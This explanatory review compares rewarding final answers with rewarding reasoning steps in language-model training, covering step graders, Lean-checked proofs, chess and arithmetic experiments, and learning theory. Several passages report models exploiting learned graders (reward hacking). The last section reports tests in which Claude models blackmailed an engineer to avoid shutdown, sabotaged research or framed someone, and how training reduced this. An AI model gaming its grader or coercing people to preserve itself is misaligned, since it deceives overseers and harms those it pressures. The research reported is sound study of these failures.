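A language model can also judge the steps directly, sometimes using a rubric that lists what a good solution must contain. A rubric for the mask problem might give one point for finding that the man uses 6 masks a day, one for multiplying by 2, and one for the answer, 12. The lucky solution would get all three points, even though it claims that there are "2 days in a day". A grader that has to write a critique before its verdict is more likely to detect that error.

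Zhang and colleagues used a large Qwen model from 2024 as the judge. The reward model trained on its labels accepted nearly all sound solutions but missed most mistakes, even in grade-school problems. Newer models are much better judges. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI to label every step in 200 proofs. The models labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. They judged proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems with 81% to 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

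All four models' grades differed from the official labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs. Either the models make the same mistakes or some of the labels are wrong. If the models make the same mistakes, a developer cannot correct them by combining several models' votes.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, try to do without a separate judge. They use mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Steps tended to be better when the model strongly favoured the sub-networks it chose, so they turned this preference into a confidence score and trained a reward model to predict it. But they measured the quality of steps with other reward models, which also make mistakes, and a model can be confident about a wrong step.

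### Programs that check a step exactly

Checking equations with a calculator can confirm that 2 × 3 = 6 and catch the error in 6 × 2 = 14, however fluent the writing around them. But 6 × 2 = 12 in the lucky solution also passes, because the equation is true and the error is in the reason for multiplying by 2.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) applies exact checks to models that use software tools. A program can check whether a request to a tool has the required form, so it can reject a request for a weather forecast that names no city. It cannot tell from the form alone whether the forecast was worth looking up. Bhat, who works at the startup CoreThink AI, uses the checks to build a program around a model without retraining the model. The method applies only to tasks whose steps a program can check, which excludes work such as summarising, where quality is a matter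 of judgement.

Mathematicians have a more powerful checker in the proof assistant Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. But someone has to write the proof in Lean's formal language, which takes expert effort. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary prose and once in Lean. The models did not see Lean's results, so they could not repair their mistakes. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. The method labelled every prose step before the first failure "correct", and the failing step and all later ones "incorrect". In one six-step proof, the fifth step contained an unjustified claim, so the method labelled the last two steps incorrect. It produced 152,005 labels for 10,634 proofs without human labelling.

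Lean checks the formal steps without error, but the labels are for the prose. A sound prose step can fail in Lean because the model applied the wrong command or rewrote an equation in the wrong direction. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model sort the failures into formal and mathematical ones, and a third model audit samples of 30. The auditor judged 77% to 93% of the prose steps sound among the formal failures, depending on the type, and the researchers removed the proofs with these failures. They kept the failures classed as mathematical, but the auditor also judged 13 of the 30 steps sound in each of the two largest classes. It disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct. A pass from Lean is therefore strong evidence that the prose is right, but a failure is much weaker evidence of an error in it.

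Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the labels to train a small Qwen model to grade proofs in prose, without Lean. The model writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. For a proof that contains a mistake, its reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and $V$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. If the model misses the fifth step of the six-step proof but catches the sixth, it gets 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Because the formula multiplies the two shares, the model usually cannot earn the first part by giving every step the same label.

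The grader learns from correct labels for each step, and its reward doesn't depend on its own reasoning. It can therefore reach the right label by bad reasoning, just as the models it grades can reach the right answer that way.

After training, the grader labelled every step correctly in 75% of the test proofs, up from 48%. Another copy of the same small model had the same amount of training in solving mathematics problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Its accuracy at solving problems rose from 30% to 47.5%, but its grading accuracy stayed at 48%.

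When the trained grader chose one olympiad proof from 16, its choice was still correct only 36% of the time, compared with 32% for a random choice. On one of the other tests, a model trained on OpenAI's human labels did better than this grader, partly because the tests define mistakes differently. That test counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas a gap alone can make a step fail in Lean.

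### Learning to please the grader

These errors matter more in training than in a one-off test, because training makes whatever the grader overrates more common. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example. A model had to find the largest possible value of

$$\frac{wx + xy + yz}{w^2 + x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

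for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4. The true maximum is $(1 + \sqrt{5})/4$, about 0.81. The solution was orderly and each step looked plausible, so the step grader gave it 0.736 out of 1, more than the average of 0.643 for wrong attempts at the problem. If that score were the reward, training would encourage neat solutions that rest on an unjustified assumption.

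While developing R1, DeepSeek tried reward models that grade each reasoning step, then abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct. Automatic labels could be unsatisfactory, and human labels were too slow to collect on a large scale. The researchers also thought that a model would inevitably learn to exploit a learned grader, and that retraining the grader would take more computing and complicate training. They still considered such graders useful for ranking finished solutions.

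Learned graders of final answers can be exploited too, so *DeepSeek-R1* didn't use them for reasoning tasks either. DeepSeek did use learned graders for general tasks with no answer key, but it added those based on people's preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds of its final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek's choices are therefore stronger evidence against learned graders than against rewarding reasoning.

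Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed the exploitation directly in *VeriGate*. When they trained a model on its combined step scores, the scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The grader's scores agreed fairly well with correctness on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

Most later attempts to fix step rewards still check the final answer. Cheng, Li and colleagues, who developed the lowest-score method in *Stop Summation*, found that training on step scores alone led to reward hacking, but that adding one-tenth as many answer-checked rewards largely prevented it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) criticizes most step graders for treating each step in isolation, and ties step scores to the final outcome.

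Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the average score of the wrong attempts from the score of each wrong attempt. The neat but mistaken solution then gets a bonus of 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093 instead of 0.736, and the bonuses for all the wrong attempts sum to zero. But the neat solution still gets a larger bonus than the other wrong attempts.

Agrawal and colleagues use the step grader only when every attempt at a question is wrong and the model would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO. Before training, their smaller model failed every attempt on 46% of the MATH problems and on 83% of a harder collection. Since the method compares attempts with one another, a model gains nothing from a trick that raises every score equally. But the method relies on the grader for the hardest questions, where the grader's scores are least reliable. It may still be worth doing, because the model would otherwise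 get no guidance on those questions.

Both methods need an answer key to tell which attempts are wrong. They can improve training on questions a developer can already mark, but they do not help with the tram line, where nobody has the answer.

### Proofs, where the reasoning is the answer

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The question already states the conclusion, so a model gets no reward for repeating it. It has to supply the argument: the numbers are 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 for some whole numbers a and b, so their sum is 2(a + b + 1). A proof is correct only if every step follows, so a reward for a correct proof is both an outcome reward and a process reward. Mario could guess the answer 12, but a guessed proof fails unless its argument is valid.

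Goldman and Siegel would therefore give a proof the same mark. They could still disagree about Mario, who might have copied out a valid proof without understanding it. Scoring whole proofs in training still penalises the sound steps of a proof with a single gap.

DeepSeek took the whole-proof approach in DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025). According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, it uses a learned proof verifier to train models to write proofs in ordinary language. This extends RL to problems with no final answer to compare, but brings back the risk that the model will learn to write flawed proofs that the verifier accepts.

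Lean removes that risk for formal proofs, because style does not affect its result. It checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the original theorem. But reading a statement is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

AI systems now write long proofs, including solutions to long-standing open problems, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note. A later example is the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of it, both with versions for Lean. The proofs show that, as a square table of numbers grows, no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to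 compute a quantity called its permanent. The problem had no answer key, and the conjecture already stated the conclusion, so a model that only repeated it would have contributed nothing.

Models do a growing part of their reasoning without writing it down, and step rewards can grade only the steps that are written. This matters less for proofs, because a written proof has to be complete no matter how its author found it.

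## Experiments that compare rewarding answers with rewarding steps

A process reward could be worth the extra effort if it helped the model get more answers right, especially on unfamiliar problems, or reach the same answers by better reasoning. Experiments so far provide fairly good evidence that a well-designed process reward improves reasoning, but mixed evidence on accuracy and very little evidence about unfamiliar problems.

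### Trace errors in school mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches using a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained one version on final answers alone. They started with five worked examples in its prompt, had it generate 96 attempts at each GSM8K training problem, and then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. They repeated this cycle up to five times. They trained another version on human-written solutions to the same problems.

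In the test, each version attempted every problem 96 times, and its most common answer counted. The version trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong and the one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3%, so the human solutions added very little accuracy.

The versions differed more in their reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had people check every step of 200 solutions from each version, all with correct final answers. The trace error, the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step, was 19.8% after training on final answers and 11.4% after imitation. The lucky mask solution, with its "2 days in a day", is an example from the version trained on final answers.

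Combining the two error rates gives the share of all problems that each version answered correctly with sound reasoning. This was about 61% (0.765 × 0.802) for the version trained on final answers and about 69% (0.777 × 0.886) for the version that imitated people.

These figures are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. If a step counts as wrong only when both checkers said so, the trace error is 7.9% for training on final answers and 4.8% for training on steps. If one checker's objection is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. Training on final answers looks worse by either standard, but the error rates depend more on the standard than on the training method.

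So far this compares a reward with imitation. To compare rewards directly, Uesato and colleagues took the version that had imitated people and trained it further in three ways. In each case, the model learned from selected examples of its own work:

- a solution with the correct final answer
- the solution, out of 96, that an outcome-supervised reward model scored highest
- a solution built one step at a time, with a process-supervised reward model choosing each step from 96 candidates.

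The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers, first when the model answers once and then when it gives the most common of 96 answers.

| Further training | One answer | Most common of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 22.3 |
| Correct final answers | 35.0 | 20.2 |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 31.2 | 17.8 |
| Process-supervised reward model | 34.4 | 17.6 |

The process-supervised reward model had no clear advantage over the outcome-supervised one. When the same reward models also chose the solutions in the test, trace errors were 3.4% with outcome supervision and 3.8% with process supervision, a difference far smaller than the disagreement between checkers. But this was a weak test of step grading, because the process-supervised reward model started as a copy of the outcome-supervised one and was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions.

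The outcome-supervised reward model seems to have done well because it had learned to judge steps. Its verdicts agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. To predict directly whether an answer is right, a reward model would have to solve the problem. Noticing a bad step is often easier. When the version with only five worked examples trained on this reward model's scores instead of on final answers, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (A reward model chose the test solutions in both cases.)

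A developer with an answer key may therefore get much of the benefit of a process reward without any step labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other tasks, bad steps can improve the score. For example, an assistant might get higher ratings by manipulating its raters.

It was also easier to tell which answers to trust when the model reasoned better. When a process-supervised reward model chose its solutions, the version trained to imitate people got 14.1% of the problems wrong. When it abstained on the 30% of problems where its solutions scored lowest, its error on the rest fell to 2.7%, about a fifth of the original rate. Abstaining in the same way cut the error of the version trained only on final answers to about a third. Uesato and colleagues are not sure that the lower trace error caused this difference,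 but if it did, lower trace error is useful even to someone who cares only about right answers.

### Choosing among finished solutions

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for step labels. They used harder problems, far more step labels, and a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. On 500 problems from MATH, their process-supervised reward model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. Their outcome-supervised reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

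These reward models only chose among finished solutions, all written by the same model, which was not trained on the grades. The experiment therefore shows that step labels produced a reward model that was better at judging solutions. It did not test whether training with that reward model would produce a model that is better at solving problems.

The two reward models also trained on different data. The process-supervised model trained mostly on convincing wrong solutions, while the outcome-supervised model trained on a random sample about ten times as large. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Some trained on a label for each step, generated by the large process-supervised model instead of people. Others trained on a single label per solution, based either on whether the large model rated the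 whole solution correct or on whether the final answer matched the key.

Step labels worked best with every amount of data. The large model's labels for whole solutions worked better than labels from the answer key. This suggests that labeling with an answer key has two separate weaknesses: it counts a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by luck, and it doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong.

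### Chess moves and the reasons given for them

Researchers can check much more of a model's reasoning automatically in chess, because a chess program can evaluate any position. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* to test how an outcome reward affects a model's stated reasons.

The researchers first trained two models of 8 billion parameters to imitate 10,000 chess analyses in a fixed format, built from the output of the chess program Stockfish. Each analysis lists three possible moves, with what each move captures, how the game might continue, and the player's chance of winning. It then names the best move. Every claim has its own place in the format, so a program can extract it and compare it with Stockfish's evaluation.

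Both models then trained with GRPO on chess puzzles. Some copies received a reward only for the strength of the chosen move, apart from a format requirement. Others received the combined reward

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Here $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the format, $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards the move, and $r_k$ is a score from 0 to 1 for claims of type $k$, such as those about captures or chances of winning. The number $\lambda$ sets the overall weight of the claim scores.

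The weights $w_k$ change during training to emphasize the types of claims on which the model scores lowest. Apart from a minimum for each type, they are proportional to $e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}$, where $\mu_k$ is the model's recent average score on claims of type $k$ and $T$ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in these scores. For example, if there are only two types, $T$ is 0.5, and the model scores 0.9 on captures and 0.4 on chances of winning, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73.

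The table gives results on new puzzles. The third column is the average error, in percentage points, in the model's stated chances of winning. The last column is the percentage of positions in which the model picked the move its own analysis rated highest.

| Model and training | Best move found (%) | Error in chance of winning | Picks its own top-rated move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
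| Qwen, reward for moves | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen, reward for moves and claims | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |
| Llama, imitation only | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
| Llama, reward for moves | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama, reward for moves and claims | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 |

When rewarded only for their moves, both models found the best move far more often, but their reasoning got worse. The Llama model's error in stating the chance of winning rose by 112% to 73 points, a larger error than it would have made by writing 50% every time. Its moves were still good, so it was evidently not choosing them by the figures it wrote down. In about 69% of positions, it rated one move highest and picked another. Siegel wants students to be guided by the reasons they give, which this model often failed to do.

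Adding a reward for the claims fixed the reasoning but barely improved the chess moves.

Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the test measured much the same claims that training had rewarded. Kim and colleagues also had three language models score the reasoning from 1 to 5. In this comparison, the models rewarded for moves alone had not first been trained to imitate the analyses, and the versions compared played about equally well. Qwen scored 3.4 with the combined reward and 2.6 with the reward for moves alone, while Llama scored 3.3 and 2.3. The tidy format may account for part of these scores.

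A smaller Qwen model trained without any analyses to imitate took different shortcuts depending on its token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it often listed legal moves at length without analysing them. With a limit of 1,024, its replies settled at about 200 tokens, and it played about as well as with the higher limit. With a limit of 512, training failed, perhaps because the model needed more room to find an approach that worked.

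### Rewards that check only the numbers

Kim and colleagues got a similar result on GSM8K with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters. The model answered 76.0% of the problems correctly when training rewarded only correct final answers, and 76.3% when training also rewarded correct and consistent steps. Adding the second reward raised the share of calculations that were correct from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of their reasoning from 62.1% to 88.9%.

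With the outcome reward, the share of correct calculations rose slightly, from 63.8% after imitation to 65.8%, but consistency fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The paper's abstract incorrectly says that the reward made the arithmetic worse.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a large difference in accuracy on the same problems when they trained an older and slightly smaller Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched a calculation in the human solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the human one. They also tried three mixtures of this reward and a reward for the final answer.

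| Weight of process reward | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 |
| 0 (final answer only) | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 49.3 |
| 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.1 |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7 |

The model rewarded only for its steps scored 10 points higher than the model rewarded only for its answers. But Palandye and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat even this gap as only suggestive. The comparison with the untrained model also exaggerates the gains from training, because that model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

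The process reward gave the model more information because it used the intermediate results in the human solutions. The last of those results is usually the answer, so the process reward in effect rewarded right answers too. A process reward also gives partial credit when every attempt at a problem is wrong, which may matter more for a weak model. The model that Kim and colleagues trained got 76% of the problems right with an outcome reward alone, so it needed partial credit less.

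Palandye and colleagues illustrate the benefit of training on steps with a problem about how much crepe paper it takes to go around a 20-by-15-foot rectangle. The model trained on answers multiplied the two sides and got 300, while the model trained on steps added the four sides and got the correct answer, 70 feet.

According to the abstract, the process reward also improved the reasoning traces, but the paper's results show the opposite. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the traces were valid after training on steps, compared with 40% after training on answers and 56% before any training. Training on steps also produced solutions that differed more in length from the human ones. The mixture with a weight of 0.9 had the most valid traces, at 60%.

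The reward may explain this. It checks numbers and ignores the words around them, so the lucky mask solution would get full marks. It may also encourage repetition. A solution with three right steps and one wrong step scores 3/4. If repeated steps count, as the formula implies, repeating two of the right steps raises the score to 5/6. A crude process reward can therefore improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse.

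### How much a lucky answer should earn

Instead of choosing one reward or the other, a developer can give lucky answers part of the credit. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, tested a range of settings on logic puzzles. They trained a tiny model, with 107 million parameters, on artificial stories about people who sell, lend, break and repair objects, and about how those people are related. There were four kinds of question:

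- *Deductive:* after all these events, who has the ivory chess piece?
- *Abductive:* one event is missing from the story. What was it?
- *Inductive:* in the examples, the sister of someone's mother is that person's aunt. How are these two new people related?
- *Analogical:* Ann is to Bill as Carol is to whom?

Let $A$ be 1 if the answer is right and $P$ be 1 if the whole reasoning trace matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

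$$R = \lambda P + (1 - \lambda) A$$

if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a matching trace always earns 1, whatever $\lambda$ is. A right answer without one earns $1 - \lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ therefore changes only how much a lucky answer is worth.

We can calculate how $\lambda$ affects training for the earlier group of eight attempts, of which three were sound, one was lucky and four were wrong. Under GRPO, the lucky attempt's advantage falls from +1 when $\lambda$ is 0 to about +0.68 when it is 0.2, −0.43 when it is 0.8, and −0.77 when it is 1.

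Zhu and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on two sets of training problems, and the best value depended on the kind of reasoning. With no credit for the trace ($\lambda = 0$), the model did worse on abductive questions than before RL. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 prevented this decline. Deductive questions improved most at 0.8. On inductive and analogical questions, the model improved at every setting, with no steady trend above 0.2.

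The test's marking probably favoured the process reward, because an answer counted as correct only if its trace also matched the reference. A model trained only on answers could have found the missing event by another valid route and still received no credit. The abductive scores may therefore have fallen because fewer traces matched the reference, rather than because fewer answers were right.

### Results on unfamiliar problems

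The chess and GSM8K tests used new problems of the same kind as those in training, so their results show near transfer at best. Only three of these studies tested transfer to less similar problems, and their results differ.

Uesato and colleagues tested their models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, leaving out those with diagrams. The model trained with the outcome-supervised reward model got 64.6% of these problems wrong, compared with 17.8% on GSM8K. All the models had error rates between 60% and 70%, with no visible trend by type of supervision. This is the most direct evidence on the question, because they trained solvers with both kinds of reward and then tested them on problems from another source. But the study is old, and it reports only whether the final answers were correct, so the models might have differed in how often they reached those answers by sound reasoning.

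Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on recent American school examinations in science and mathematics, which came out too late to be in the pretraining data. The reward models had been trained to grade solutions to mathematics problems, but not physics or chemistry problems. For each question, each reward model chose one of 100 solutions. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions with the right answer.

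| Exam | Questions | Outcome-supervised | Process-supervised | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| Mathematics competitions | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

(The text of the paper gives the number of questions as 224, but the exams in its table add up to 234, which also fits the overall percentages better.)

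The process-supervised reward model did better than the outcome-supervised one on every exam. In physics and chemistry together, it chose a right answer about 83% of the time, compared with about 73% for the outcome-supervised model. Its ability to recognise good solutions had carried over to other sciences. On all three exams outside the competitions, the outcome-supervised model did worse than taking the most common answer, which requires no reward model.

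This is good evidence that a grader can transfer to new questions, but it has the same limits as the result on MATH. The samples are also small, with a difference of four questions in physics.

Zhu and colleagues tested their model on puzzles with more events and more distracting detail than it had seen in pretraining. RL trained the model on only some combinations of length and detail. On deductive, inductive and analogical questions, the average improvement on untrained combinations was about 50% to 70% of the improvement on the trained ones. On abductive questions, the model got worse on untrained combinations.

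In one case, RL covered everything except the easy puzzles from pretraining, and the share of easy abductive puzzles that the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts fell by 18 percentage points. These experiments all gave the trace a weight of 0.8, so they show that a process reward does not guarantee transfer or even prevent forgetting, but not whether an outcome reward would have done better or worse.

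### Whether final scores contain enough information

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, a learner that gets one score for a whole attempt does not need far more examples than one that gets a score for each step.

Their main theorem is about a learner with a fixed collection of $N$ attempts, each with $H$ steps and a total score. The learner considers many rules for scoring single steps and picks the one whose scores come closest to adding up to these totals. It can then use the step scores as if a grader had supplied them.

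Let $\pi$ be any policy, meaning a way of choosing steps. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total score that the policy would really earn, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the average that the learned rule predicts. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(M/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $M$ is the number of rules the learner considered and $C(\pi)$ measures how well the collection covers the steps that the policy takes. The error shrinks as the collection grows, even though the learner never sees a score for a single step.

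A rule can score one step too high and the next too low, and still get the total right. But when many different beginnings lead to the same point in a task, and many different endings follow from it, errors in the beginnings cannot cancel errors in the endings in every combination unless the errors on each side are constant. So if the totals are nearly right throughout, the errors on each side of that point must be nearly constant, and they cannot build up when a policy combines the same steps in a new way.

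Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of rewarding steps probably comes from the training algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the final scores. This fits the finding that a reward model trained on final answers learned to judge steps.

#### The coverage assumption

The coverage term compares how often the policy takes a step in some situation with how often the collection contains it:

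$$C(\pi) = \max \frac{\text{probability of the step under } \pi}{\text{probability of the step in the collection}},$$

where the maximum is over every situation and step. If the policy takes a certain step in half of its attempts and the collection contains it in only 5%, $C(\pi)$ is at least 10.

The size of $C(\pi)$ depends on what counts as a situation. Suppose a task consists of ten choices between left and right, the collection contains random choices, and the policy always goes left. If earlier choices don't affect the current situation, each step is twice as common under the policy as in the collection, so $C(\pi)$ is 2. The complete path is much rarer in the collection, because only one random attempt in 1,024 goes left every time.

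For a language model, the situation normally includes all the text so far, so two attempts that began differently are never in the same situation again. In the example, $C(\pi)$ then rises to 1,024, and the learner needs 512 times as many attempts for the same guarantee. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss a method that trains language models on people's preferences. Process rewards need similar coverage, so the theorem's comparison between the two kinds of reward still holds. But with either kind, the guarantee may require more data than anyone could collect.

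Coverage can fail completely on problems unlike those in training. If a new problem leads to a situation that the collection never contained, the denominator is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. For example, if the model that adds where it should multiply is trained only on questions about two bags of two, no number of final scores can show that adding is the wrong method. A grader who objected to the addition could correct the method before it failed on other questions.

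The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the step scores. If the step scores measure soundness, an answer key breaks this assumption, because it gives the lucky mask solution full marks despite the wrong step. The learner would need the number of sound steps in each attempt, which an answer key cannot supply. Giving all the credit to the last step when the answer is right would satisfy the assumption, but the step scores would no longer measure soundness. The theorem therefore compares two ways of reporting the same judgement. It does not address the choice between rewarding right answers and rewarding sound reasoning, which depend on different judgements.

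#### Chances of success and exponential cases

Jia and colleagues also examine step scores based on where a step leads, like those in *Math-Shepherd*. Suppose one step lowers a solution's chance of success from 80% to 60%, and a step in another solution raises its chance from 10% to 30%. Scoring each step by the chance of success after it favours the harmful step, 0.6 to 0.3. Scoring each step by the change in that chance gives the harmful step −0.2 and the helpful one +0.2. They prove that using these changes as a process reward, if they are known exactly, doesn't alter which policy is best, but that using the chance of success after each step can lead to a worse policy.

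The main theorem applies to a fixed collection of attempts. In most RL for language models, the model keeps writing new attempts, and what it learns affects later ones. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which shares all three authors with the earlier paper, studies this case. It gives a method that learns efficiently from final scores if a single collection of attempts could, in principle, cover every policy under consideration reasonably well.

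But they also construct a two-step task in which final scores are far less useful than step scores. The reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. With a score for each step, known methods need a number of attempts that grows roughly as $d^2$, so doubling $d$ roughly quadruples the attempts. With only a final score, the number grows exponentially with $d$. Such tasks may be rare in practice, but they show that outcome rewards can be less informative than process rewards, even on problems of the same kind as in training.

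### The experiments side by side

The table gives the main comparison from each experiment, and the kind of new problem on which the researchers tested it.

| Study | Trained | Rewards or labels compared | New problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Solvers and reward models | Final answers; imitation of human solutions; scores from both kinds of reward model | Held-out GSM8K; pre-algebra from MATH | Similar accuracy; fewer trace errors after imitation or with a reward model; no visible trend on pre-algebra |
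| Lightman and colleagues | Reward models only | Final-answer labels; step labels | Held-out MATH; recent science and mathematics exams | Step labels better on both; 72.9% against 63.8% on the exams |
| Kim and colleagues, chess | Solvers | Moves; moves and checkable claims | Held-out puzzles | Equally good moves; much better reasoning with claims |
| Kim and colleagues, GSM8K | Solver | Final answers; answers and steps | Held-out GSM8K | Equal accuracy; more correct and consistent steps |
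| Zhu and colleagues | Tiny solver | Six weights for a matching trace, given a right answer | Longer and more cluttered puzzles, some of them covered in RL | Answers alone harmed abductive scores; deductive gains peaked at a weight of 0.8 |
| Palandye and colleagues | Small solver | Final answers; matching steps; three mixtures | Held-out GSM8K | Steps alone 10 points more accurate, but with fewer valid traces |

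## Teaching a model the reasons for good conduct

Developers train language models both to answer correctly and to behave well. In training for good behavior, the right action takes the place of the correct answer, and the reasoning explains why the action is right. The training examples can show good conduct alone or also give the reasons for it.

Developers have trained models on reasons of this kind for several years. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own replies and then trains on the revisions. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it replies. In May 2026 Anthropic published two studies of what the reasons add.

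### Refusing with and without reasons

Both studies use tests that tempt a model to misbehave. In one test, a model handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. The emails show that a man called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short version of one of the studies, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

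The full version, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), attributes the misbehavior to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When a model had to act on its own and use tools such as email, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

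Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on near-copies of the tests. Claude generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competitor. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model did not act unethically, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The fine-tuned model's average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

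They then changed how the model wrote the examples by adding instructions to its system prompt, the text a developer puts before a conversation. For instance, they told it to admit uncertainty and to be open about what it was doing. They removed these instructions before training, so Claude Sonnet 4 saw only the replies. As before, they kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on the best of these sets cut misconduct to about 3%.

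Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the weaker examples contained some reasons too. In one, an AI that assesses damage to ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". Most of that reply is about repairs and the AI's goals. In a reply written under the extra instructions, the AI goes through its ethical obligations one by one, and plans to object openly to an unfair performance measure and use the proper channels. The better examples therefore gave more reasons and showed the model what it could do instead of misbehaving.

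### Advising people on their own dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test may remove the symptom and leave the cause. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. They based it on Claude's constitution, which Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes as a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company intends for the model. They made the set as follows:

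1. They divided the constitution into small sections.
2. For each section, they generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
5. Claude answered, with a system prompt that encouraged replies in line with the constitution.
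6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit it better.

In one conversation, the user is responsible for the cybersecurity of a power grid. Staff have to approve any automatic defence that might affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay this causes, and the user asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number, since it doesn't know the grid well enough and thinks the people responsible should decide. It asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of the earlier power cut. It also suggests letting the system take small, reversible measures immediately while people approve the larger ones.

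The table gives the rate of misconduct on the three tests after each kind of training.

| Training data | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|
| None of these sets (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22 |
| Near-copies of the tests, good conduct only (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Near-copies with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3 |
| Near-copies with more ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | 1 |
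| Advice (3 million tokens) | 1 |
| Advice, without step 4 | 2 |
| Advice, without step 6 | 19 |

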